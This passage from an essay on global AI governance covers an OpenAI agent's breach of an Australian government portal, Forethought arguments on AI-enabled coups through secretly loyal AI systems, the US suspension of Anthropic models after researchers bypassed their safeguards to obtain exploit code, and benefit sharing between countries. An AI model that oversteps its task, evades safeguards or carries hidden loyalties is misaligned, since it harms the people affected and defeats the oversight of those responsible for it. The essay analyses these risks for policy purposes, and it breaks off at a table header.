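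No one has been prosecuted either. The experts in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) wanted charges. But according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police said they opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, though no court has tested that. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself was at fault, and OpenAI says it never intended the breach.

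On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that ignored their safety duties, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government may also make it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks AI incidents, points out that the recommendations on reporting and criminal law only ask officials to "consider" these changes. The legislation is due in 2027.

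Australia's new standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Australia's leverage is access to its customers. This should work fairly well on OpenAI, which told parliament that it would welcome a duty to report. It would not work on a secret government project in another country or a laboratory with nothing to sell in Australia, and a country with a much smaller market would have less leverage.

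The case also illustrates Goodin's problem. Nobody could have consulted Australia about this risk, because nobody foresaw that a question about skin medicines would end in a break-in. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If developers had been required to consult only the people they expected to affect, they would have missed nearly all of these organisations. It would be more useful to give countries a say in general rules made beforehand, such as limits on what an untested agent may do on the open internet.

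### Why a kind ruler still dominates

Australia found out about the breach because a foreign company decided to tell it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would be more troubled by this dependence than by the small loss of data. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. A slave whose owner lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because he avoids interference only as long as the owner stays kind.

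The words "at will" matter because every government interferes with people when it taxes them or makes them drive on one side of the road. Pettit doesn't count this as domination if the people subject to the laws control the government on reasonably equal terms, for instance through elections and courts where they can challenge it.

If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, other countries would keep their independence only because it let them, even if it gave its medicines away, prevented wars and left their elections alone. Their ministers would learn to avoid saying things that annoyed its government, whether or not it ever threatened them. A promise not to interfere would change little unless someone could enforce it.

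Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter doubt that the mere ability to interfere takes away much freedom. They think freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose owner will almost certainly never interfere keeps most of his freedom. This objection is reasonable when the power is brief and its holder is well known. But a lead in superintelligence might outlast the leader who won it. Suppose each new leader has only a 5% chance of abusing the power. Over 20 leaders, the chance that at least one will abuse it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. So even someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference has good reason to fear a power that passes to unknown successors.

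### A world government by accident

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme case in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that the first AGI project might become the government of the world in practice, without anyone having planned it:

1. If developers can make AGI obey anyone, they have to choose whom. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would have the last word when the AI's written rules were unclear or needed changing.
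2. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn AGI into superintelligence. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
3. Unless other countries had stopped it in time, the project would decide what happened next to everybody. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

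In the last step, the project dominates everyone else even if it hands power back, because nobody could have forced it to. The second step is the most doubtful, because of the problems of hidden nuclear weapons and slow factories, and MacAskill and Hadshar admit that their list of feats is speculative. They present the note as work in progress and hold its conclusions weakly. They argue that nobody can rule the scenario out, since nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be, how long it would last or how much it would depend on outsiders. A project that still needed another country's chips would have to take that country's wishes into account.

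Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. No higher authority could take over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it gave them access to the model. A group of governments would be the hardest for outsiders to resist, because it would have more force, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. Forethought nevertheless favours such a group, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

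MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democratic countries. They doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy, and fear that pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. They also argue that the benefits of including everyone would be modest. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion makes it only about ten times larger. And they cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

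Counting in multiples makes sense if the aim is to bring a variety of moral views into the decision, but much less if people have a right to a say. A project that represents 800 million people leaves out 7.2 billion, and giving voters in Ohio a say does not weaken the complaint of someone in Lagos. The survey is a reason to worry about how a world electorate might vote, but no democracy takes the vote away from the 31% of its own citizens who like strong leaders.

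MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. They point out that frightened outsiders might otherwise steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. But such assurances are hard to make credible, because outsiders could hardly enforce them once the project had superintelligence. Outsiders would have to get their guarantees while they still had something the project needed.

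### Would any other arrangement be better?

Defenders of a national project can reply that the world is already unequal. Five countries can veto any resolution of the Security Council, and nine have nuclear weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to the danger. It seems odd to insist on global consent for AI when nobody obtained it for hydrogen bombs. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a world free of domination before AI development may continue, but it doesn't show that the existing arrangement is fair. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country joined them. Power is also divided at present, so a small country that dislikes one great power can often turn to another, an option it would lose if one country gained a decisive advantage.

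A better defence appeals to necessity. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, and firefighters may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, though neither has the owner's permission. Similarly, a government might say that it had to reach superintelligence first because a tyrant was about to do so and there was no time to ask anyone.

Like self-defence, necessity excuses an act only if the danger is real and nothing less harmful will work. The person acting also must not have caused the emergency, and an American crash programme could fail that condition by provoking China to race. There is still time to consult other countries, even if they could not agree on much.

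Even a real emergency excuses only what it requires, so the hiker may burn the firewood but not keep the cabin. The Roman republic gave a dictator sweeping powers in a crisis, normally for no more than six months, but the custom failed once Sulla and Julius Caesar held the office without that limit. Forethought recommends that a joint AGI project start with temporary rules and a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. The members would then have to be able to enforce that agreement against whoever had gained the most from the temporary rules.

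A world government could dominate people even if it gave everyone a vote. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Today a dissident can flee abroad and a country can refuse to join an alliance, but nobody could leave a world state. If that state had superintelligence, rebellion might be impossible too. A permanent majority could also ignore the same minority for generations while following every voting rule. So including more countries reduces one kind of domination, but people would also need courts, protected rights and some power that the central body could not take back.

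### Who "the country" would be

The argument that a democratic winner would be better assumes that the country's people, or at least its lawful institutions, would control the AI. A company or a few officials might control it instead. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the people most likely to seize power with AI are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could do so even in an established democracy.

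Like Aschenbrenner, they start from the fact that rulers still need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Advanced AI could do much of those people's work, and it would make a coup easier in three ways:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. A human officer can put the constitution before an order, but an AI will do so only if its makers have designed it to.
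- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with access to the development process could make a system serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Such loyalties might be hard to detect, and could pass to later systems if AI did most of the work of building its successors. The official chain of command would look normal until the moment it failed.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have systems better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons development or cyberattack, while courts, legislators and rival parties had only ordinary tools.

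The danger is greater during an intelligence explosion because the gap between the newest systems and everyone else's would be widest. Voters might also have little chance to intervene. The United States elects a president every four years, so a critical period that lasted 12 months and could begin at any time would have only about a one in four chance of including a presidential election.

It is unclear whether AGI would be safer in the hands of a company or a government. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a government because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. A company's chief executive might control its AGI by outwitting or ignoring the board, or control might fall to its largest shareholders, who are a small part of the public. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the government to take over a private project eventually, perhaps in a hurry. But a government project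 would give control of the AI to heads of state and military officials, two of the three groups that Davidson and colleagues fear most. It would also remove the check that companies and governments now place on each other, since a government can prosecute a company, and a company can refuse a government's orders or at least make them public.

A democracy could reduce these dangers by having independent experts test its AI systems for hidden loyalties, requiring several branches of government to approve the most dangerous uses, and giving courts and legislators capable AI of their own. Without such protections, democratic control would depend on how a few people behaved. The protections would have to be in place before the critical period began, since a president with an obedient AI workforce would have little reason to agree to them afterwards.

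These protections would still do nothing for people abroad. In 427 BC Athens, one of the most direct democracies in history, voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled against it. The Athenian assembly voted again the next day and narrowly decided to spare most of them, but the Mytileneans had no vote either time.

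## Who should have access to the most capable systems?

People abroad have no vote on how American companies build AI, but most of them can use it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, and offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners who look for security flaws in software. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

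### The June order

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model had then pointed out several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic thinks Mythos finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

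*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagree about the seriousness of the bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no company could release a new model if the government recalled every one with such a narrow weakness. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

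Anthropic's evidence is more detailed, though it comes from an interested party. In its tests, eight other models produced the same demonstration code as Fable. They included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, but Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos. By the time Fable returned, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more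 requests that are harmless. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this was the first export control on specific AI models.

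Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shows that the legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. It also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

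Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, which would pass on part of the technology. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and BIS does not count giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, especially over dangerous answers, which might themselves be controlled technology. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. The House would hardly have needed to do so if the law already covered remote access. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court.

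The legal detail matters because a private letter gives the officials who write it so much discretion. Ten days earlier, a presidential order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the export controls amounted to a licensing system. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the controls. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but a company or a foreign customer could not have known whether they had.

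### How other countries reacted

Foreign governments objected mostly that the controls treated allies and rivals alike. The European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At that week's G7 summit in France, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access, and President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. The leaders discussed a way for "trusted partners" to get the best American models, which Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes as a way to build defences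 against rivals such as China.

Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch". The law professor Théodore Christakis thinks it should not be read as a deliberate one aimed at Europe, and he is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But if a French hospital relies on Fable, a decision in Washington can stop its work even when nobody there wishes France any harm. Pettit would call this domination, and restoring access after 19 days did not end it.

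Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Using two suppliers costs little and protects against an order to one company, but it would not help much if both suppliers were American and the US government restricted the whole industry. Building a European alternative would be expensive. Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, estimates that Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

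Brookings argues that the order also hurt the United States by undercutting the government's own plan to have the world adopt American AI. A country that wants influence through its technology needs foreigners to rely on that technology, and they will be slower to do so after seeing access cut off on a Friday evening.

### Passports, purposes and chips

Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The June order would have kept out a French nurse while leaving an American criminal eligible. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on the weights themselves might even bar some of the foreign researchers needed to fix a model's safeguards. Still, American police can arrest a hacker in Ohio but not one in a country that refuses to extradite him, and a foreign army could do more damage than either hacker. These risks are a reason to exclude particular governments, companies and people, but they don't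 justify excluding about 96% of the world's population.

Another approach is to grant access by purpose and verify who is asking. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified, and each organisation's tier determines which security work it may do. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and also restricts the cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model.

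Giving the risky abilities only to a few vetted users addresses the danger much better than restricting access by nationality, because millions of people can still have the ordinary abilities. It isn't precise, though, since a request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Anthropic deals with this by making Fable refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so a small software firm that hasn't been vetted gets less help than a large one that has.

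Somebody also has to decide who passes the vetting. Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and the trade association Nasscom reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. A month later, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the report. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America. Vetting can be fair only if applicants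 know the criteria and can appeal, and it would help if the person deciding had nothing to gain from the decision.

Chip export controls restrict the ability to train and run large systems at all. The United States both loosened and tightened these controls in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sellers must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough chips and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips being exported.

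In November BIS tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 760 H200s, whereas the largest AI data centres have many tens of thousands of chips. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

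The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It exempts certain American-owned customers in all of these countries except the Emirates. A Brazilian university that wants its own chips may have to wait for a licence, while an American company building a data centre in São Paulo might not have to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the official reason as the risk that the chips will be diverted. But the exemption also pushes these countries to rent from American companies, which leads to the dependence that Carney warned about.

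Customs officers can at least find and count chips, and chip controls leave people free to use existing models over the internet. The weakness of these controls is that a chip works equally well for a hospital and an army. They also raise the same legal question as the June order. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The November rule also formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration had never enforced.

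### Models that nobody can switch off

A developer that publishes a model's weights does not have to decide who gets access. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model, adapt it to a local language and keep using it during any diplomatic dispute, without sending data abroad. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have built much of their foreign appeal on open weights, and the June order was good publicity for them.

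Open weights don't make a country fully independent. The company can withhold its next model, and running a large model takes advanced chips, which the United States controls. A Chinese model may also come with Beijing's restrictions on political content. But a government that has downloaded a model gets to keep it, which is what Macron was asking for.

The same permanence is the main argument against publishing. When Anthropic learned about the weakness in Fable, it trained a new filter and applied it to every user. A company that has published its weights can't do that or see how people use the model, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing is reasonable when the worst likely use would be tolerable, or when anyone who wants the model's abilities can already get them elsewhere. Mythos does not seem to meet either condition yet, but it may meet the second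 fairly soon because open models trail by only months.

American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so, oddly, a company that publishes its model weights may escape controls that apply to a company that keeps its weights private.

### A head start for defenders

The argument for keeping dangerous abilities scarce is about who gets them first. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a hospital's software has 20 flaws. The hospital has fixed the ten that ordinary tools find, and a new model finds eight more for anyone who runs it. If the hospital gets the model first, it can fix those eight before attackers use the model to find them.

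- If the hospital gets the model first and fixes those eight, an attacker who gets it later finds nothing new.
- If both get it on the same day, the attacker has to use only one of the eight before the hospital has fixed it.
- If the hospital never gets it, because its country is not on the list, all eight are waiting for the first attacker who steals the model or obtains one like it.

A restricted release is a good idea if it gives defenders a head start, but if attackers get the model anyway, it can leave excluded countries worse off than no restriction would. Those countries still get some of the benefit, because when an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, customers in Malawi get the fix too. But Glasswing's American members have no reason to examine the Australian statistics portal that OpenAI's agent broke into, or software written only for Malawi's tax office.

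Even close allies have lost much of their head start. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the model's release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, as Wang estimates, ENISA waited for between a third and a half of that time. It still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI safety institute. Yet in November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had Mythos 5.2. The company did not disclose its tier, so this may not mean much, but it suggests that vetting need not follow military alliances.

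The case for restricting access is stronger in biology. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Defenders would need a much longer head start against a model that could help someone design a pathogen, so restrictions on it should last longer too.

### A right to the benefits of science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including China. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so a foreigner who lost access to Fable in June could not have used it against the Commerce Department. Member states owe this right mainly to their own people, though they also have a rather vague duty to cooperate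 with each other. India, for example, might have to help Indians get access to advanced AI, but it can't make an American company provide that access.

The right is more useful as a moral claim. Fable learned from text that people in nearly every country wrote, and it can help a student or a doctor in Nairobi as much as one in Boston. Someone who wants to withhold it from the doctor in Nairobi should need a reason that concerns her, and the June order did not include one.

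Under Article 4, governments may restrict this right, but only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. A published rule that reserved hacking functions for vetted users could probably meet that standard, but a private letter that excluded every foreigner without giving reasons probably could not, even if the government's worry was genuine.

A right to the benefits of science also does not include a right to every tool that produces them. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep the smallpox virus, but everyone benefits from the vaccine that wiped the disease out. Similarly, a person could be entitled to Fable but not to Mythos, and a country without Mythos could still ask a Glasswing member to examine its tax software and report the flaws. The country would get most of the protection without the means of attack, but it would have to show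 its code to a foreign company, which would learn of the flaws first. In May, India's securities regulator set up a task force on tools like Mythos, partly because of a related concern about confidential data.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have bargained before over access to a technology with civil and military uses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear energy, a promise of help from states that had the technology, and a commitment from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

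A similar bargain over AI would give countries reliable access to capable models for medicine, education and defence against hackers. In return, they would promise not to build or steal the most dangerous systems, and would accept checks. The leading countries would also have to accept limits.

Misuse should in one respect be easier to prevent with AI than with nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada had little control over the plutonium once it had delivered the reactor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can let customers use it without handing over the weights, and can cut off a customer who starts planning an attack.

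But the line between peaceful and military use is much harder to draw for AI than for uranium. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. By 5%, a country has already done roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%, but inspectors can still take a sample and measure its enrichment. No similar measurement can show whether a person who asks an AI to find software flaws plans to fix them. Theft of a model is also harder to detect than theft of uranium, because the model is still on its owner's servers.

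The pace of AI development would also complicate a treaty on access. A reactor can supply electricity for 40 years, but a promise of access to AI is worth little if it means last year's model. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was already a version out of date on the day the Commission confirmed it. A treaty would have to specify how far the promised system could lag behind the newest one, and the leading companies would want a large gap wherever the newest system was dangerous.

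Most governments would give up little by signing as countries without the technology, because they could not build a frontier model anyway. China could build one, and it would not accept depending on American permission. The nuclear treaty dealt with this by recognizing China as one of the five nuclear states. An AI version would need at least two privileged members, and the other countries would remember that all five nuclear states still have their weapons more than 50 years after the treaty came into force.

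Nuclear diplomacy offers one good answer to the fear of being switched off. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to load one large reactor. A member state can buy from it if it can't get fuel elsewhere. An international body could similarly keep a copy of a model like Fable, with its safeguards, on guarded servers outside the United States, and start it up if Washington cut a country off without good cause. Hospitals in that country could then keep working, and nobody would have to publish the weights. Anthropic or one of its rivals would have to agree to hand over the copy, and the US Commerce Department could still stop the transfer with another letter like the one it sent on 12 June.

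## How should the benefits be shared between countries?

A country could have permanent access to a model like Fable and still get little of the wealth that AI produces. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping called for helping developing countries with AI to prevent a "new historical injustice", a phrase he did not define. In *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*, an article from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, analysts connected the phrase with earlier technologies that enriched their owners and left latecomers dependent, such as colonial railways that ran from mines to ports. Rachel Adams, who heads an African research group on AI governance, thinks poor countries could use AI every day and still be at the bottom of the AI economy, supplying data, minerals and cheap labour.

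Some of the benefits will spread without any policy. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish gains that reach other countries passively, through markets, from gains shared deliberately. President Trump relies mainly on the first kind. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), he told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November 2026 that American AI was already bringing prosperity to people around the world, and that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Markets will probably spread cheap software and new medicines widely. But they serve people who can pay, and a poor country that mainly sells its workers' labour may have less to sell once machines can do the same work.

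### What would a very rich country owe?

Much of the modern philosophical debate about rich and poor countries starts from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what class or talents they would have. He thought they would allow economic inequalities only if these improved the position of the worst-off. He meant this rule to apply within each society, rather than between countries.

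Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that John Rawls's difference principle should apply to the whole world. Trade and investment already join countries in a single economy, and nobody earns the luck of being born above an oilfield. Being born in the country with the leading AI laboratories seems to be a similar kind of luck. Under Beitz's rule, that country could keep more than an equal share only if the world's poorest people would be worse off under any more equal arrangement. The usual argument for letting rich people keep more is that they would otherwise work and invest less, but this argument gets weaker if machines do most of the work.

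Thomas Pogge reached a similar conclusion in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He argued that rich governments harm the poor, and don't merely fail to help them, because they write rules on trade, debt and patents that foreseeably keep people poor. To end severe poverty, he proposed a levy on the use and sale of natural resources that would initially raise around 1% of world income. For Pogge, it would matter whether the leading AI country had also used patents or chip licences to keep poorer countries from building their own industries.

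Rawls did not accept these extensions. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that well-ordered countries must help "burdened societies", those too poor or too badly organised to maintain decent institutions, but only until they can do so. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other chooses a quieter life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second. The example fits AI only partly, because countries such as Malawi never had the option of building a frontier laboratory.

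In a 2005 article, Thomas Nagel argued that people owe each other economic justice only when they live under the same government, which forces them to obey its laws and claims to act in their name. In his view, foreigners have a right not to be killed or enslaved, and to help if they are destitute, but not to a fair share of another country's wealth. This seems to free the first country to reach superintelligence from most obligations to foreigners, unless it begins to rule them. Nagel thought that a colonial power that claimed authority over people also took on duties of justice to them, so a country that made rules for everybody else could hardly claim that it owed them no justice because they were foreigners. He expected that global justice, if it ever came, would follow unjust concentrations of power that people then had reason to reform.

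The four philosophers agree on a minimum. If a country became a hundred times richer, even Rawls and Nagel would require it to relieve destitution abroad, which would cost it a tiny part of its income. The four disagree about nearly everything above that minimum, and most of the money would be above it.

### The claim from contribution

A poorer country can also demand a share on the grounds that its people helped to make the product, without relying on any general theory of equality. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives this as one reason to distribute AI profits widely, since generative AI gets its value from text and images that people produced over centuries. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong makes a related complaint in the CNA article. He calls it "digital extractivism" when low-paid workers in Kenya and Nigeria label data for language models, and communities near data centres lose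 water and electricity, while the profits go to a few American and Chinese companies.

This claim should appeal to people who dislike redistribution, because it only requires that contributors be paid. But it is hard to work out how much each contributor is owed. If companies paid countries by the amount of text each had put online, English speakers would get most of the money. Chinese speakers would get about 1.1%, although roughly a sixth of the world's people live in China, and people whose languages are mostly spoken rather than written would get almost nothing. The labellers and miners have a stronger complaint about their wages than about profits, and better pay would partly resolve it. People who contributed nothing would get nothing under this claim, though they may be the poorest and would share fully in the risk.

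### The common good principle

Bostrom offered a much shorter answer in his 2014 book. Under his common good principle, people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, records his advice that countries should start cooperating early, while nobody knows who will gain most. He recognised that early cooperation is difficult because few governments yet take the subject seriously. Agreeing on a principle seemed a suitable first step, because countries would give up almost nothing by doing so.

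The principle that AI should benefit humanity changes little. A president who wants his country to be first and a diplomat who wants a joint laboratory could both sign it, because each believes his own plan would benefit humanity. The principle doesn't specify how much a country must share, by when, or who decides whether it has done so.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to say more without settling the old disputes about equality. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's views, whatever those views are now. For economic equality, they look for a simple function that turns the weight someone now gives it, large or small, into the weight they should give it under certain special circumstances that would hold during a transition to superintelligence. They call this a "vector field", after the diagrams in physics that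 have an arrow at every point. People who start at different points may stay far apart, but if most of the arrows point the same way, the direction is useful to all of them.

Under the heading of allocation they discuss four such circumstances:

- **Risk to outsiders.** A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of superintelligence. If it turns out well, fairness requires that she get some of the benefit. She can't wait to claim damages afterwards, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or be paid.
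- **Reshuffling.** Wealth and power might become much more concentrated, or pass to quite different people. Anyone who dislikes these changes, or expects to lose from them, has a reason to want more continuity.
- **Ignorance of the winner.** Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or where. Most people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, so they would gain from an agreement that works like insurance.
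- **Abundance.** A very rich world could satisfy many modest aims for a tiny part of its output.

If a state were rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, the important thing would be that it gave 0.1% rather than nothing. Bostrom and colleagues call the willingness to give such a small share epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In another of their examples, 5% of world output pays everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year, but the world economy would first have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings.

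Some considerations do not favour wider sharing. Continuity protects whoever is rich now, and a poor country might prefer a thorough reshuffle. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if people swapped places at random, those who started poor would expect to gain. The method also doesn't help with a government that cares only about being ahead of others, because such a government would use the extra wealth from a larger economy to stay ahead.

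### A worked example

Take a world with an output of 100, in which one country produces 30 and all the others together produce 70. AI multiplies the first country's output by 100 while the rest of the world stands still. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount, whether income goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. The country's gain is then

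ln(3,000/30) = ln 100 ≈ 4.61

Now suppose the winner gives away 10% of its output. It keeps 2,700, and its gain falls to ln 90, or about 4.50. The others rise from 70 to 370, more than five times what they had. The table gives the results for other amounts. The last row divides the world's output equally per person, assuming the winner has 4% of the world's population, as the United States does.

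| Share given away | Winner's output | Winner's gain in welfare | Others' output | Others' gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
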